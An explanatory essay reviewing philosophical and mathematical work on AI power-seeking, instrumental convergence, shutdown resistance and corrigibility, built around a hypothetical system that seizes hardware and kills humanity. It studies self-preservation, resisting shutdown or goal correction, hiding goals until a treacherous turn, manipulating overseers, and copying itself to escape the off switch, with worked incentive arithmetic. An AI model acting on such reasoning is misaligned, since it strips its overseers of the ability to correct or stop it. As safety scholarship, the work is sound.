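Part of the belief that resources are always useful can be proved, and Sienicki and Sienicki set out the conditions. Let Π₁ be the set of plans that a system can carry out now, and let Π₂ be the set it could carry out with some extra resource. Suppose Π₂ contains every plan in Π₁ and perhaps some new ones. If V(π) is the expected score of plan π, then

max V(π) over Π₂ ≥ max V(π) over Π₁

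The best of the old plans is still available with the same score, so the best plan in the larger set must score at least as high. (If the scores approach an upper limit without reaching it, the limit for the larger set must be at least as high.) Suppose a chess program has one plan that would win 40 games and another that would win 60, and a new processor adds a third that would win 75. Its best result rises from 60 to 75. If the third plan would win only 20, the program can still use the second, so its best result stays at 60.

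The two sides of the inequality can be equal, and often are. A warehouse full of cement, for example, doesn't help a chess program. Bostrom makes a similar point about information, whose value in the standard formal models is never negative but is zero if the information could not change any decision. The inequality also doesn't show that a system would find the better plan or carry it out well.

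The claim holds only if the system's goal and surroundings stay the same, its old plans still serve that goal as well as before, and it gives up nothing to get new options. A gift fits these conditions much better than a seizure or even a purchase does. Acquiring a resource can break them in several ways.

Acquiring resources takes time that could be spent on the goal. A machine with 30 days to compute digits of pi could finish with fewer digits if it spent 29 days seizing hardware, because it would have only one day left to compute.

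Other people may also respond. If a bank catches the chess robot stealing, it will call the police, and the robot's owners, who would have let it play for years, may unplug it. The robot then loses plans it had before the theft, so Π₂ no longer contains everything in Π₁ and the proof fails. Gaining resources can also change the environment. A system that forecasts next winter's demand for electricity would make its task harder by taking over hundreds of data centres, because their consumption is part of that demand.

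Sienicki and Sienicki therefore compare whole courses of action from the same starting point, counting all the drawbacks of each. The system has a reason to acquire the resource only if the course that includes acquiring it has the higher expected score. Evidence that successful agents tend to have many resources wouldn't show which course scores higher. Rich companies own large computers partly because they are rich, and a poor company could go bankrupt buying one. The system also calculates the expected score from a model of the world that may be wrong, so a theft can have the higher expected score and still fail.

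The inequality holds almost universally, but it does not support Piper's scenario. It means that gaining options without giving anything up never makes the best achievable result worse, whereas her system gets its options by attacking everyone who might stop it.

### Why computing power stands out

Omohundro names space, time, matter and free energy as the basic resources that could help with nearly every goal. Computing power differs from a material such as steel because it also improves an agent's planning. An agent with more compute can look for better ways to use its steel, money and time, and to get more compute. Omohundro adds that if a system uses its resources to make its own algorithms more efficient, it benefits for as long as it runs.

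Compute also lets software copy itself, since a second copy needs only somewhere to run. Omohundro argues that running many copies in different places would make the loss of any one less serious. He adds that each copy would usually still try to preserve itself, because it would be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. Bostrom mentions greater speed, longer running times and backups as further uses of compute.

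Bostrom argues that even goals that seem to need few resources can give a system a reason to gain more. A superintelligent system (one far more capable than any human) that cares only about what happens on one planet would still have a reason to collect matter from other stars. It could use the matter to build computers that work out better uses for the planet, and defences to protect it. Each new computer might add very little, but once the system can build a space probe that copies itself, it has to build only one, so even a tiny gain would be worth the effort.

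This argument depends on resources becoming almost effortless and free to acquire. Most systems can't acquire them that easily, so it matters how quickly the benefit of each addition of compute shrinks. Suppose a system generates plans at random and their quality follows a bell curve. The table shows how far its best plan is above the average in standard deviations, a measure of how much quality varies.

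| Plans considered | Average quality of the best plan | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 0.6 |

Each step needs ten times as much computing power as the last and adds less. A real planner doesn't guess at random, and it could use some of its extra computing power to find better planning methods, which might keep the gains high for longer. But there is no general reason to expect the gains to stay high forever.

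Omohundro's account implies a limit to how much a rational system would spend on chips. He argues that such a system divides its resources so that the last unit spent on each part of its work adds the same amount to its expected score. If chips would add less than something else, the system should buy the other thing. The insurer with the faulty storm model, for example, should pay for weather measurements before more chips. A system that followed this rule would often want money more than chips.

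Some goals require almost no computing power. A device that opens greenhouse windows at 25 degrees has no use for a data centre. Bostrom observes that an agent with access to good expert advice may not need much intelligence of its own. His example from nature is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain. He expects an agent to value extra intelligence very highly at least when its goals are fairly unbounded and it has a chance to become the first superintelligence and shape the future as it likes. Piper assumes that her system is in roughly that position, but very few of the systems people build are.

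### Sharadin's objection

The philosopher Sharadin argues that Bostrom's thesis relies on the idea that gaining resources promotes almost any goal, but doesn't explain what it means for an action to promote a goal. The obvious answer is that the action makes success more likely, though it is hard to say what the action should be compared with.

One proposal is to compare it with doing nothing. Sharadin tests this on a job applicant called Artie, who is certain to get the job as long as he does nothing, and will lose it if he so much as sends an email to ask about it. Doing nothing clearly promotes his goal. But doing nothing can't be more likely to succeed than doing nothing, so the proposal gives the wrong answer. After finding similar faults in other proposals, Sharadin adopts a definition that always compares two particular actions. Doing A rather than B promotes goal G if

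P(G | A) > P(G | B)

The convergence argument depends on what an agent would do if it did not acquire extreme amounts of resources. If the alternative is to acquire none, extreme amounts would help with almost any goal, but this is worrying only if the agent has no option in between. Sharadin compares the agent to a man called Brett, who would do better by eating people than by eating poison, whatever he wants from life. This is no reason to fear Brett, since he will nearly always have something else to eat. Similarly, Sharadin suggests, people could guarantee every agent a moderate income, so that it never had to choose between extreme amounts of resources and none.

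Sharadin thinks the premise is false if the alternative is a moderate amount of resources, although the conclusion would be alarming in that case. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now is as likely to succeed with $1 as with $1 million. Some goals, such as being middle-class, rule out great wealth. Sharadin concludes that the argument from convergence gives people no reason to be scared. He reaches the same conclusion using another account of promotion, on which an action promotes a goal by bringing the world closer to what the goal describes.

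The stick-of-gum example supports this objection better than the new definition does. A maximiser compares all its options anyway, so the definition doesn't change what it would choose. The example, however, shows that a moderate amount of resources is enough for many goals. Bostrom could reply, as he did about the 32 paperclips, that a little doubt always remains. The shop might have run out of gum, and a millionaire could send people to ten other shops. But that tiny improvement justifies getting a million dollars only if it outweighs the downsides of getting them, and nobody can make a million dollars in time to buy gum right now.

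Piper's scenario survives the objection, because a system told to be as confident as possible does better with an extreme amount of hardware than with a moderate one. The objection is much more damaging to the generalisation from her system to almost all others. Sharadin says that Bostrom gives no reason to expect most goals to need extreme resources, and this seems right. But goals that do need them may still be common among those people would give to a powerful system. People don't need a superintelligence for a small task like buying gum, but a company might well tell one to maximise profit, which is an open-ended objective.

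### Useful, wanted, and wanted at any cost

Even if resources would help with most goals, agents might not go to extremes to get them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds three claims in this area that are easy to confuse:

- **Usefulness:** some things, such as power and resources, would make success more likely for a wide range of goals.
- **Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
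- **Catastrophic pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

Bostrom argues that because resources are useful for a wide range of goals, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad objects that agents have more than one goal. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

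This example fits the maximiser's inequality from Piper's scenario. The robbery is certain to succeed, so p is 1, and the money is useful, so u₁ is greater than u₀. Thorstad still doesn't rob the bank, because c, his loss in everything else he values, is greater than the gain. Omohundro's chess robot would rob it, because the robot cares only about chess and so its c is zero. Both have a use for the money, so its usefulness can't explain why they act differently.

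The step from pursuit to catastrophic pursuit is even larger. Thorstad hopes to receive his salary every month, and in that sense nearly everyone pursues money. Far fewer people rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to take control of the world, partly because they would be unlikely to succeed but also because most people would not find world domination appealing. If a system asked its owner to rent more chips, that would be evidence of pursuit, but very little evidence about whether it would kill anyone to get them.

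Piper's scenario depends on catastrophic pursuit, because her system exterminates humanity to have all the hardware, rather than just finding hardware useful or buying some of it. She can assume this about one imaginary machine, but to make the story a warning about capable AI in general, she would need a reason to think that such systems would usually go that far. Thorstad argues that neither the leading informal arguments nor the theorems of Alexander Turner and colleagues, which were meant to give the subject a mathematical basis, provide one.

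His standard may be higher than the danger requires. People could have reason to worry even if only a small minority of AI systems would pursue resources in catastrophic ways, because a single sufficiently capable system could cause a catastrophe. His example is also about a human with ordinary scruples. Whether AI systems have anything similar is a separate question, and he addresses it by citing the moral understanding that language models show.

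Thorstad explains that misalignment, meaning goals its developers did not intend, is not enough to make a system go so far. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but would threaten nobody. He describes two more serious faults. In catastrophic underweighting, a system gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. In rapid swamping, it may give that harm considerable weight, but it can gain so much of something else that the gain outweighs the harm.

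Whether the benefit of more hardware can outweigh a system's penalty for harming people depends on how its goal is scored. Suppose a system gains one point for every digit of pi it computes and loses a million points for disempowering humanity. If seizing the world's hardware would let it compute more than a million extra digits, and it is sure of succeeding, it will make the attempt. Now suppose its score is the probability that its answer is right, which can't exceed 1. If it loses even 2 points for the same harm, no amount of hardware could make the attempt worthwhile.

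## What the mathematical results on power-seeking show

Bostrom's thesis is that resources and continued operation help with a wide range of final goals, but without a way to count goals, nobody can check how wide the range is. Turner, Smith and colleagues proposed a way to count them in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). They proved that in certain simplified worlds, for most goals it is best to keep options open and stay switched on. The paper appeared at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2021, and several later theorems build on it. How these theorems apply to Piper's scenario depends on what "most" and "power" mean in the proofs, because the theorems are not about chips or people.

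### Counting goals in a small world

The theorems use a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that makes a sequence of choices. The world is in one of a fixed list of states. In each state the agent picks an action, which determines the next state or the probabilities of several possible next states. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving every state a number. A policy lists which action the agent takes in each state, and an optimal policy earns the highest expected total reward. Each step into the future multiplies a reward by γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1. The closer γ is to 1, the more patient the agent is, meaning that later rewards count for more.

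Suppose a machine can either shut itself down permanently or enter a control room, where it must choose between sorting parcels forever and painting fences forever. If it weights future rewards almost as heavily as immediate ones, the brief visit to the control room barely affects its total reward, so it chooses whichever of the three final states has the highest reward.

Suppose nobody knows the machine's goal, and we draw the three rewards at random from the same distribution. Each final state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutting down is optimal one time in three and staying on is optimal the other two. With 99 jobs instead of two, staying on is optimal 99 times in 100.

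These odds depend on γ, which sets how much future rewards count. When γ is 0, only the rewards for the off state and the control room matter, so staying on is optimal half the time, however many jobs are available through the door. If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and there are two jobs, the chance that staying on is optimal is 1/2 + γ/6, or about 58% when γ is 0.5.

The argument also works without random draws if we take any three different rewards, such as 10, 5 and 0, and list every way of assigning them to the three final states.

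| Off | Sorting | Painting | What a patient machine does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | shuts down |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | shuts down |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | stays on |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | stays on |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | stays on |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | stays on |

Whenever shutting down is best, swapping its reward with that of either job makes staying on best. So each reward function that favours shutdown has two counterparts that don't. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among all the rearrangements of the rewards, which staying on can't lose. In larger worlds, the proof requires that the futures following one action fit inside the set of futures following the other once some states have swapped names.

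The 2021 paper proved only that the larger set wins at least as many votes as it loses, and raised the question of whether a much larger set would win by more. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proved that it does. If the larger set contains n copies of the smaller one, it does at least as well as the smaller one for a share n/(n + 1) of the rearrangements, which again gives 99/100 for 99 jobs.

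### How the theorem defines power

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure it with a quantity that they write in capitals:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here s is a state, R is a reward function, and V*(s) is the total discounted reward from s onwards under the best policy for R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change the reward it gets there. The fraction in front converts the total into an average per step, so the result doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

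If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the off state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single random reward. In the control room, the machine can choose the better of two jobs, so its POWER is 2/3, the average of the better of two random rewards. With 99 jobs to choose from, its POWER would be 0.99. POWER in this sense measures the value of having options, not authority over anyone, so a person who lives alone and has many hobbies could have a lot of it.

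The theorem doesn't simply follow from defining power as whatever helps agents pursue their goals, because going for POWER can be a mistake for most goals. In one example from the paper, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only a third of random reward functions. Similarly, someone who wants milk from the corner shop doesn't walk to the railway station first, even though they could reach many more places from there.

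The result about shutdown applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. These agents tend to avoid shutdown because they could never leave it, and they tend not to end up in any one particular state forever if they can reach others where they could also stay. In Pac-Man, walking into the ghost on the left leads to a single "game over" screen, while surviving leaves thousands of possible futures. Most reward functions therefore favour survival, including some that look nothing like the game's normal score.

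The same reasoning applies to a robot idling in the middle of a room. Most reward functions don't favour staying in that exact spot forever, because there are so many other places to be. Similarly, few reward functions favour shutdown, because it is one final state among many and the agent can't leave it. The theorem doesn't show that being off is especially unattractive.

The paper's only link from these results to Piper's scenario is an unproven conjecture that patient optimal agents will accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. The paper adds that there is not yet a formal understanding of whether, when or why agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others. A separate model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares does include resources, with its own rules for how they grow.

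### Agents that are not optimal

Real AI systems rarely find the best possible policy for a complicated task. Turner and Tadepalli therefore replaced optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. A decision procedure has settings, such as the rewards in the table. It is retargetable away from shutdown if rearranging the settings can turn every choice of shutdown into a choice of something else. A machine that always shuts down, regardless of its settings, is not retargetable.

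Many procedures meet the condition, including one that always picks the worst outcome, one that picks the best of a few random options, and a satisficer, which accepts anything good enough. Suppose a satisficer accepts any final state with a reward of at least 3 and chooses among those at random. In the two rows of the table where the off state has a reward of 0, it always stays on. In the other four, the off state is one of two acceptable final states, so it stays on half the time. Averaged over the six rows, it stays on two-thirds of the time, just as the maximiser does.

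The theorem also covers quantilizers, but only if their base distribution gives every outcome the same probability. The quantilizer that Taylor proposed as a safeguard could use a base distribution that reflects what people would ordinarily do. If people usually let a machine shut down when its work is finished, such a quantilizer may also allow shutdown, however many other outcomes exist.

Rolling a die to choose among the three final states also leaves the machine on two times in three, even though a die has no goals. Turner and Tadepalli include random choice among their examples. So "tend to seek power" in the paper's title describes where a procedure usually ends up, not what it would sacrifice or risk to get there. Piper's system goes to extreme lengths for hardware, which is a much stronger kind of seeking.

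Whether a system is retargetable also depends on its ability. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the Atari game in which another program exploited the reappearing key, an early learning program called DQN can't find its way out of the first room. No choice of rewards will make it leave, so it isn't retargetable in this sense. A program that can explore the nearby rooms will stay for the key in the first room if keys are worth more than swords, and will leave to get a sword if someone swaps the two rewards. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, since people want methods that can train systems for many tasks. In 2022 they attributed the lack of danger from existing agents to limited ability rather than to the absence of a tendency to seek power.

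### Agents that learn a goal in training

Training rules out many possible goals, so a trained system's goal isn't drawn at random from all of them. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) account for this in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that an agent learns a goal in training, in the form of internal representations of outcomes it favours and disfavours. They also assume that this goal is equally likely to be any member of what they call the training-compatible goal set, which contains all the reward functions that fit the training.

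Krakovna and Kramar use the example of CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level to reach a coin. If the coin is always at the far end during training, "get the coin" and "reach the far end" earn the same rewards, so the training data can't determine which goal the agent has learned. Krakovna and Kramar then consider a new situation in which the agent can either shut down or avoid shutdown. They show that rearranging the rewards can make avoiding shutdown the better option without changing any reward the agent received in training. The counting argument then applies to the goals that training has left open, and avoiding shutdown is better under most of them.

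This is closer to how people build AI systems, but it still relies on strong assumptions. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, points out that the result was derived mathematically, not found by experiment, and that it replaces an idealised assumption about optimal behaviour with one about compatibility with training. The agent must have learned something that works like a reward function, and training must not have settled the relevant rewards. If its training included many shutdowns and rewarded it for accepting them, fewer rearrangements of those rewards would fit the data. Training methods may also heavily favour some compatible goals over others, and counting each goal once would then give the wrong odds.

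### Random desires and incomplete rankings

Philosophers have also studied the question using other tools from decision theory. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow draws an agent's desires at random and works out which choices those desires make more likely. He finds some convergent tendencies, including keeping options open, but they are weaker and more mixed than Bostrom's list suggests. According to Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Gallow does not count power-seeking among these tendencies.

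Thorstad notes two further points of Gallow's. First, disempowering humanity might remove options, since it would leave an agent with fewer other agents to deal with. Second, an agent may tend to keep its options without tending to make them as secure as possible. For example, someone may choose a flat near a station because it makes travel easy, without considering guarding the tracks.

Tarsney is more sympathetic to convergence. He assumes an agent that maximises expected utility, and measures its power by the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. His only assumptions about its goal are that the agent isn't completely indifferent between outcomes, and that no goal is ruled out and no outcome is favoured in advance.

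If one situation offers everything another does and more, an agent with a random goal is more likely than not to choose it, though it might be indifferent. Tarsney also defines a stronger kind of advantage, in which the agent can improve on its old prospects in every direction. If extra compute let a system steer events a little better towards any outcome it might want, the system would prefer the extra compute under nearly every possible goal, and would even accept a small risk to get it. Tarsney names compute, along with money and energy, as a resource that might work this way, but he warns that this involves "quite a bit of idealization". Most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others.

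Gallow had objected that some definitions of power make it a tautology that power is useful. Tarsney grants that his first results are elementary, but thinks they still matter because they imply a willingness to take risks and cover familiar cases such as survival. An agent that survives can usually choose to do nothing, and so keeps the only prospect it would have had if destroyed.

Many options can't be ranked by power at all unless one knows something about the goal. Imagine four possible outcomes and two ways of influencing them. The veto lets an agent eliminate one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The boost lets it raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. Consider two agents:

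- One is easy to please. It dreads a single outcome, worth 0, and values the other three at 1. The veto gives it an expected utility of 1, and the boost gives it 5/6.
- The other is hard to please. It values a single outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. The veto gives it 1/3, and the boost gives it 1/2.

Neither option is more powerful in a sense that predicts both agents' choices. Tarsney proves more generally that no ranking of every possible situation by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals are completely unknown.

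The problem shrinks as an agent approaches absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Both agents would prefer absolute power to the boost. The agent that is hard to please would also prefer it to the veto, while the one that is easy to please would value the two equally, because the veto already gives it the highest possible score. Tarsney therefore finds convergence more predictive for AI systems with a good chance of near-absolute power than for systems in a world of many rivals, where bids for power are risky and require giving up other things.

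If a system already expects a high score and would lose it in a failed bid for power, the attempt may not be worth the risk, even if success would bring near-absolute power. Tarsney leaves open how often random goals would justify a bid with a limited chance of success and a lot to lose if it failed. This case matters most for Piper's scenario.

### Thorstad's criticisms and the replies

Thorstad accepts the mathematics but denies that it supports the claim that AI systems would disempower humanity. One of his complaints is that the argument switches premises. It needs the premise that agents would pursue resources or power to a catastrophic degree, but the theorem only gives a reason to think that agents avoid shutdown. Shutdown avoidance would help to explain why people couldn't stop a system that was already trying to take over, but it doesn't show that a system would try. An agent can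 also seek POWER for a benign purpose, such as saving whales.

Resisting shutdown may bring a system into conflict with people, even if it never wanted to rule anyone. This makes human interference more important to Piper's scenario than competition for chips. But a system that resists shutdown wouldn't necessarily harm people, because it might persuade its owner to leave it on. The theorem doesn't show whether it would resort to harm.

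Thorstad also argues that, if the counting argument were sound, the danger would be easy to remove. He imagines replacing the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. If the machine in the earlier example had two jobs and a Dreamland of 98 states, going to Dreamland would be optimal for 98% of random reward functions. Either most agents would go there, which would give people a simple safeguard, or a clever agent would see that the 98 states are all much like being switched off and treat them as one. In the second case, counting states doesn't predict the agent's behaviour, so the original argument about shutdown fails too.

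The best reply is to give up the literal count and specify what kind of goal the agent has. A machine whose goal is painted fences gains nothing from Dreamland, however many rooms Dreamland has, because it can't paint fences from inside. Many goals that people would give a machine concern the outside world, and for those goals Dreamland is as bad as being off. The conclusion then holds for such goals, but because of what the goals are about, not because of the number of states. Turner and Tadepalli's own analysis shows that the result depends heavily on what one counts. If *Montezuma's Revenge* offers five first moves and only one keeps the character alive, most reward functions over *moves* favour one of the four fatal moves, while most reward functions over *final outcomes* favour survival.

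His deepest objection is that an agent acts on the goal it has, not on rearrangements of it. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a person who prefers robbery, but that doesn't show he could easily have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder creates many more rearrangements that favour crime, without making him any more likely to be a criminal. Similarly, if a capable system learns its values from reasonably good training, most rearrangements of those values may never have been likely.

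Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this, noting that not every rearrangement is equally likely because designers try to specify good reward functions. But they add that a reward function without bad incentives may be hard to specify. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem is a further reply, since it counts only goals that fit the training. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), by Richard Ngo and colleagues, gives a reason to expect bad goals in particular. A system with misaligned goals might behave well in training because it expects supervisors to penalise anything else. It would then earn high rewards, which would reinforce the goals that led it to behave that way. If this happens, training could favour power-seeking goals instead of removing them. But this is an argument about how training works, so someone could accept every power-seeking theorem and still reject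 it.

Turner himself gave another reason for caution in his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), where he argued that a system trained with rewards need not end up trying to get reward. Reward adjusts the network during training and so affects how it behaves later, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will pursue reward in unfamiliar situations. Similarly, a child who gets sweets for practising the piano may come to love or hate music without caring mainly about sweets. Turner and Tadepalli mention the essay in a footnote to their theorem, and *The Veto Variable* treats it as a general warning against drawing conclusions about trained systems from optimal policies. If Turner is right, we can't treat the share of reward functions that favour staying on as the share of trained systems that would resist being turned off.

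Turner and Tadepalli suggest that different rewards would produce different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. They call this speculation. Neither paper claims to prove that people will build AI systems that seek power over the world.

### A system that wants more compute

Piper's system meets some of the theorems' assumptions. Shutdown resembles a state with no exit, because it would end the system's work unless someone later restarted it. The system also pursues a result that it can keep improving while it runs. Extra hardware, if free and unconditional, would let it do more without taking away anything it could already do.

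A variation on the toy world shows how much the benefit of getting more hardware depends on the risk involved. Suppose a system can complete any one of three projects on its own chips, and any one of nine, including those three, with extra chips. With random rewards between 0 and 1, the best of three projects averages 0.75 and the best of nine averages 0.9. If the system can get the chips without risk, they improve the result for two-thirds of goals, those whose best project is among the six new ones, and worsen it for none. But if the system has to seize the chips, and a failed attempt leaves it switched off, which is worth 0.5 on average, then the attempt raises the average score across all goals only if its chance of success is above 62.5%. For the third of goals whose best project was already within reach, seizing the chips gains nothing even if it is certain to work.

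The assumption of an unknown goal doesn't fit Piper's example at all, because she specifies her system's goal. One can work out directly how much the estimate would improve and what would be lost if the attempt failed, without asking which actions would serve most goals. The theorems are more useful for a system whose goal nobody knows, but applying them then also requires assuming that its goal resembles a random draw.

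The theorems also assume that an agent has abilities a real system may lack. Turner and colleagues give the example of a lottery. It would be odd to say that a player has the power to win just because some choice of numbers would win, since nobody knows which numbers to choose. They therefore define a second version of POWER that counts only what an agent knows how to achieve. By that measure, a data centre adds nothing to the power of a system that can't get its software to run there.

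Tarsney's case of near-absolute power most closely matches the end of Piper's story, when the system has the world's computers and nobody is left to interfere. At the start, the system has limited hardware, and billions of people could respond to what it does. Whether it would try to gain that power depends on its chances of succeeding from this starting position.

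## Why a system might resist being switched off

A machine that is switched off halfway through a calculation never delivers an answer, so a machine whose goal is to deliver one has a reason to stay on, even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) quotes Stuart Russell's version of this point, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", to explain why many goals give an agent a reason to prevent shutdown. If a robot ranks plans by how likely they are to end with coffee on the table, a plan in which someone switches it off in the kitchen ranks low. This argument starts from a known goal, so it doesn't depend on counting possible goals, as the toy-world argument of Turner and colleagues does.

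The strength of a system's reason to resist depends on the odds. Suppose a system will finish an estimate in a week, and there is a 10% chance that people will switch it off before then. If it could disable the switch without anyone noticing, its chance of finishing would rise from 90% to 100%. But if people would notice one attempt in five and switch the system off, its chance would fall to 80%, and it would do better to leave the switch alone. A system that is one minute from finishing has almost nothing to gain by disabling the switch, while one that computes digits of pi always has something to lose by being switched off, because its task never ends.

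### Keeping a goal and hiding it

People can also interfere with a machine by changing its goal. If they retrain a forecasting system to write poetry, it stays on but makes no more forecasts. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) argues that a maximiser has a reason to prevent such a change, because it judges the change by its current goal. Even if the system understands that its programmers meant to give it a different goal, that knowledge doesn't give it a reason to help them correct their mistake.

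Both kinds of interference can give a system a reason to hide its goals. Bostrom calls the extreme case a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves as its programmers intended until it is too powerful for them to correct. Hiding its goals helps the system only if people would step in once they knew them, and the system has to predict what people will notice and believe. So a system could have a reason to avoid shutdown without being able to deceive anyone about it.

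In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that rationality requires an agent to protect its goals. They distinguish means-rationality (adopting suitable means to an end) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). The argument for instrumental goals relies only on means-rationality. A woman saving for a holiday fails to take the means to her end if she spends the money on shoes while she still wants the holiday, but not if she has stopped wanting it. Similarly, an agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby fail to take the means to any goal it still has.

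A commenter in the LessWrong thread *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* suspects that this is a dispute about words. The commenter thinks the systems to fear would want something in the way that Gandhi wanted to avoid murder. Someone like that would refuse a pill that removed the aversion, because they might then murder people. The paper seems right that an agent can drop a goal without any error of reasoning. But a maximiser compares possible futures using the goal it has when it chooses. If that goal is to calculate digits of pi, it would reject becoming a poet because it would then calculate fewer digits. The timing problem is therefore a good reason to doubt that every rational agent would guard its goals, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a maximiser would.

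### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell et al., 2016) looks for conditions under which a machine would benefit from leaving its off switch alone. In the game, a robot considering an action has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or tell the human its plan and wait while she decides whether to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's objective is to do whatever is best for the human, but it has incomplete information about what that is.

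Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to a human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits for her decision, and she knows whether the action is good or bad for her, she allows it when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot keeps its off switch because her decision gives it information it doesn't have.

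Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot never does worse by deferring to a perfectly rational human, and does better if it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad for her. The benefit shrinks as the robot becomes more certain which it will be. The table keeps the two payoffs fixed and varies only the probability that the action is good. Its last column assumes that the human is equally likely to make a mistake whether the action is good or bad.

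| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of asking an informed human | Asking is best if she errs less often than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 43% of the time |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% of the time |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% of the time |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | no error rate is low enough |

In the last row, asking and acting are equally good if the human never errs, and acting is better if there is any chance of a mistake. Sometimes a machine should overrule a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch. But a system that overrates its own judgement might treat competent adults the same way. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of robot beliefs and human errors, and shows that the robot's choice depends on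 only five statistics.

Piper's system belongs in the last row because it is certain of its goal. Its goal also isn't the good of the people who can switch it off. If they switch it off because it is about to kill them, they lower its expected score, so by its own standard they are making a mistake. It learns nothing from their decision about how to make a better estimate, so the reason for deferring to them no longer applies.

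### Why simple fixes fail

Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. It should let people alter it or turn it off, and should not manipulate or deceive them. It should also repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and make sure any system it builds is correctable too. They examine several ways to achieve this, using an imaginary agent with a shutdown button.

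One possible fix is to subtract points when the agent deceives people or blocks its off switch. The agent would still benefit from misleading people, so it would have a reason to look for ways to do so that the penalty's definition missed. Soares and colleagues compare this to fixing a toaster that burns the bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

Making the agent uncertain about its goal, as in the off-switch game, works only if it is uncertain about the right thing. In the paper's example, programmers tell a system to maximise people's internal satisfaction and let it learn what satisfies them, expecting to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The system might learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist people who tried to stop it from drugging everyone, because it is quite sure that satisfaction is what counts.

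Another idea is to reward the system for shutting down when someone presses the button. Suppose its ordinary work is worth 10 points and there is a 50% chance that people will press the button. If obeying is worth 4 points, the system can expect 7 without interfering. If it can talk people out of pressing the button while losing only 1 point, it can expect 9, so it talks them out of it. If obeying is worth 16 points, it can expect 13 without interfering and 16 by getting people to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. A reward of exactly 10 points removes both incentives, but only until the value of the system's work changes.

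A technique called utility indifference adjusts a system's reward so that the system expects the same score whether or not anyone presses its shutdown button. Soares and colleagues show that their version leads to strange behaviour. Suppose a system scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. It expects 5 if it only watches. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, which scores 10, and the adjustment would make a press worth 10 as well. The system therefore builds the arm, because doing so raises its expected score from 5 to 10.

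The same adjustment leaves the system unwilling to accept even the slightest inconvenience to preserve its shutdown behaviour as it acquires more hardware or starts new programs. If it spread to rented servers, pressing the shutdown button might stop the original but leave its copies running. Soares and colleagues concluded in 2015 that none of the proposals met all their requirements, and that even defining shutdown is difficult for a system that is halfway through constructing a building with heavy machinery, for example.

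### Thornley's incomplete preferences

Thornley (2024) proves three theorems about a wider class of agents. Roughly, an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and one that prefers the button pressed will try to get it pressed. An agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up now to control the button later. This is awkward for developers because a system needs patience for long projects.

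In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that the first theorem leaves out what happens when people ask an agent to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. He adds that a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous. This is a fair reply for a system that gives weight to people's wishes, but Piper's system gives them none.

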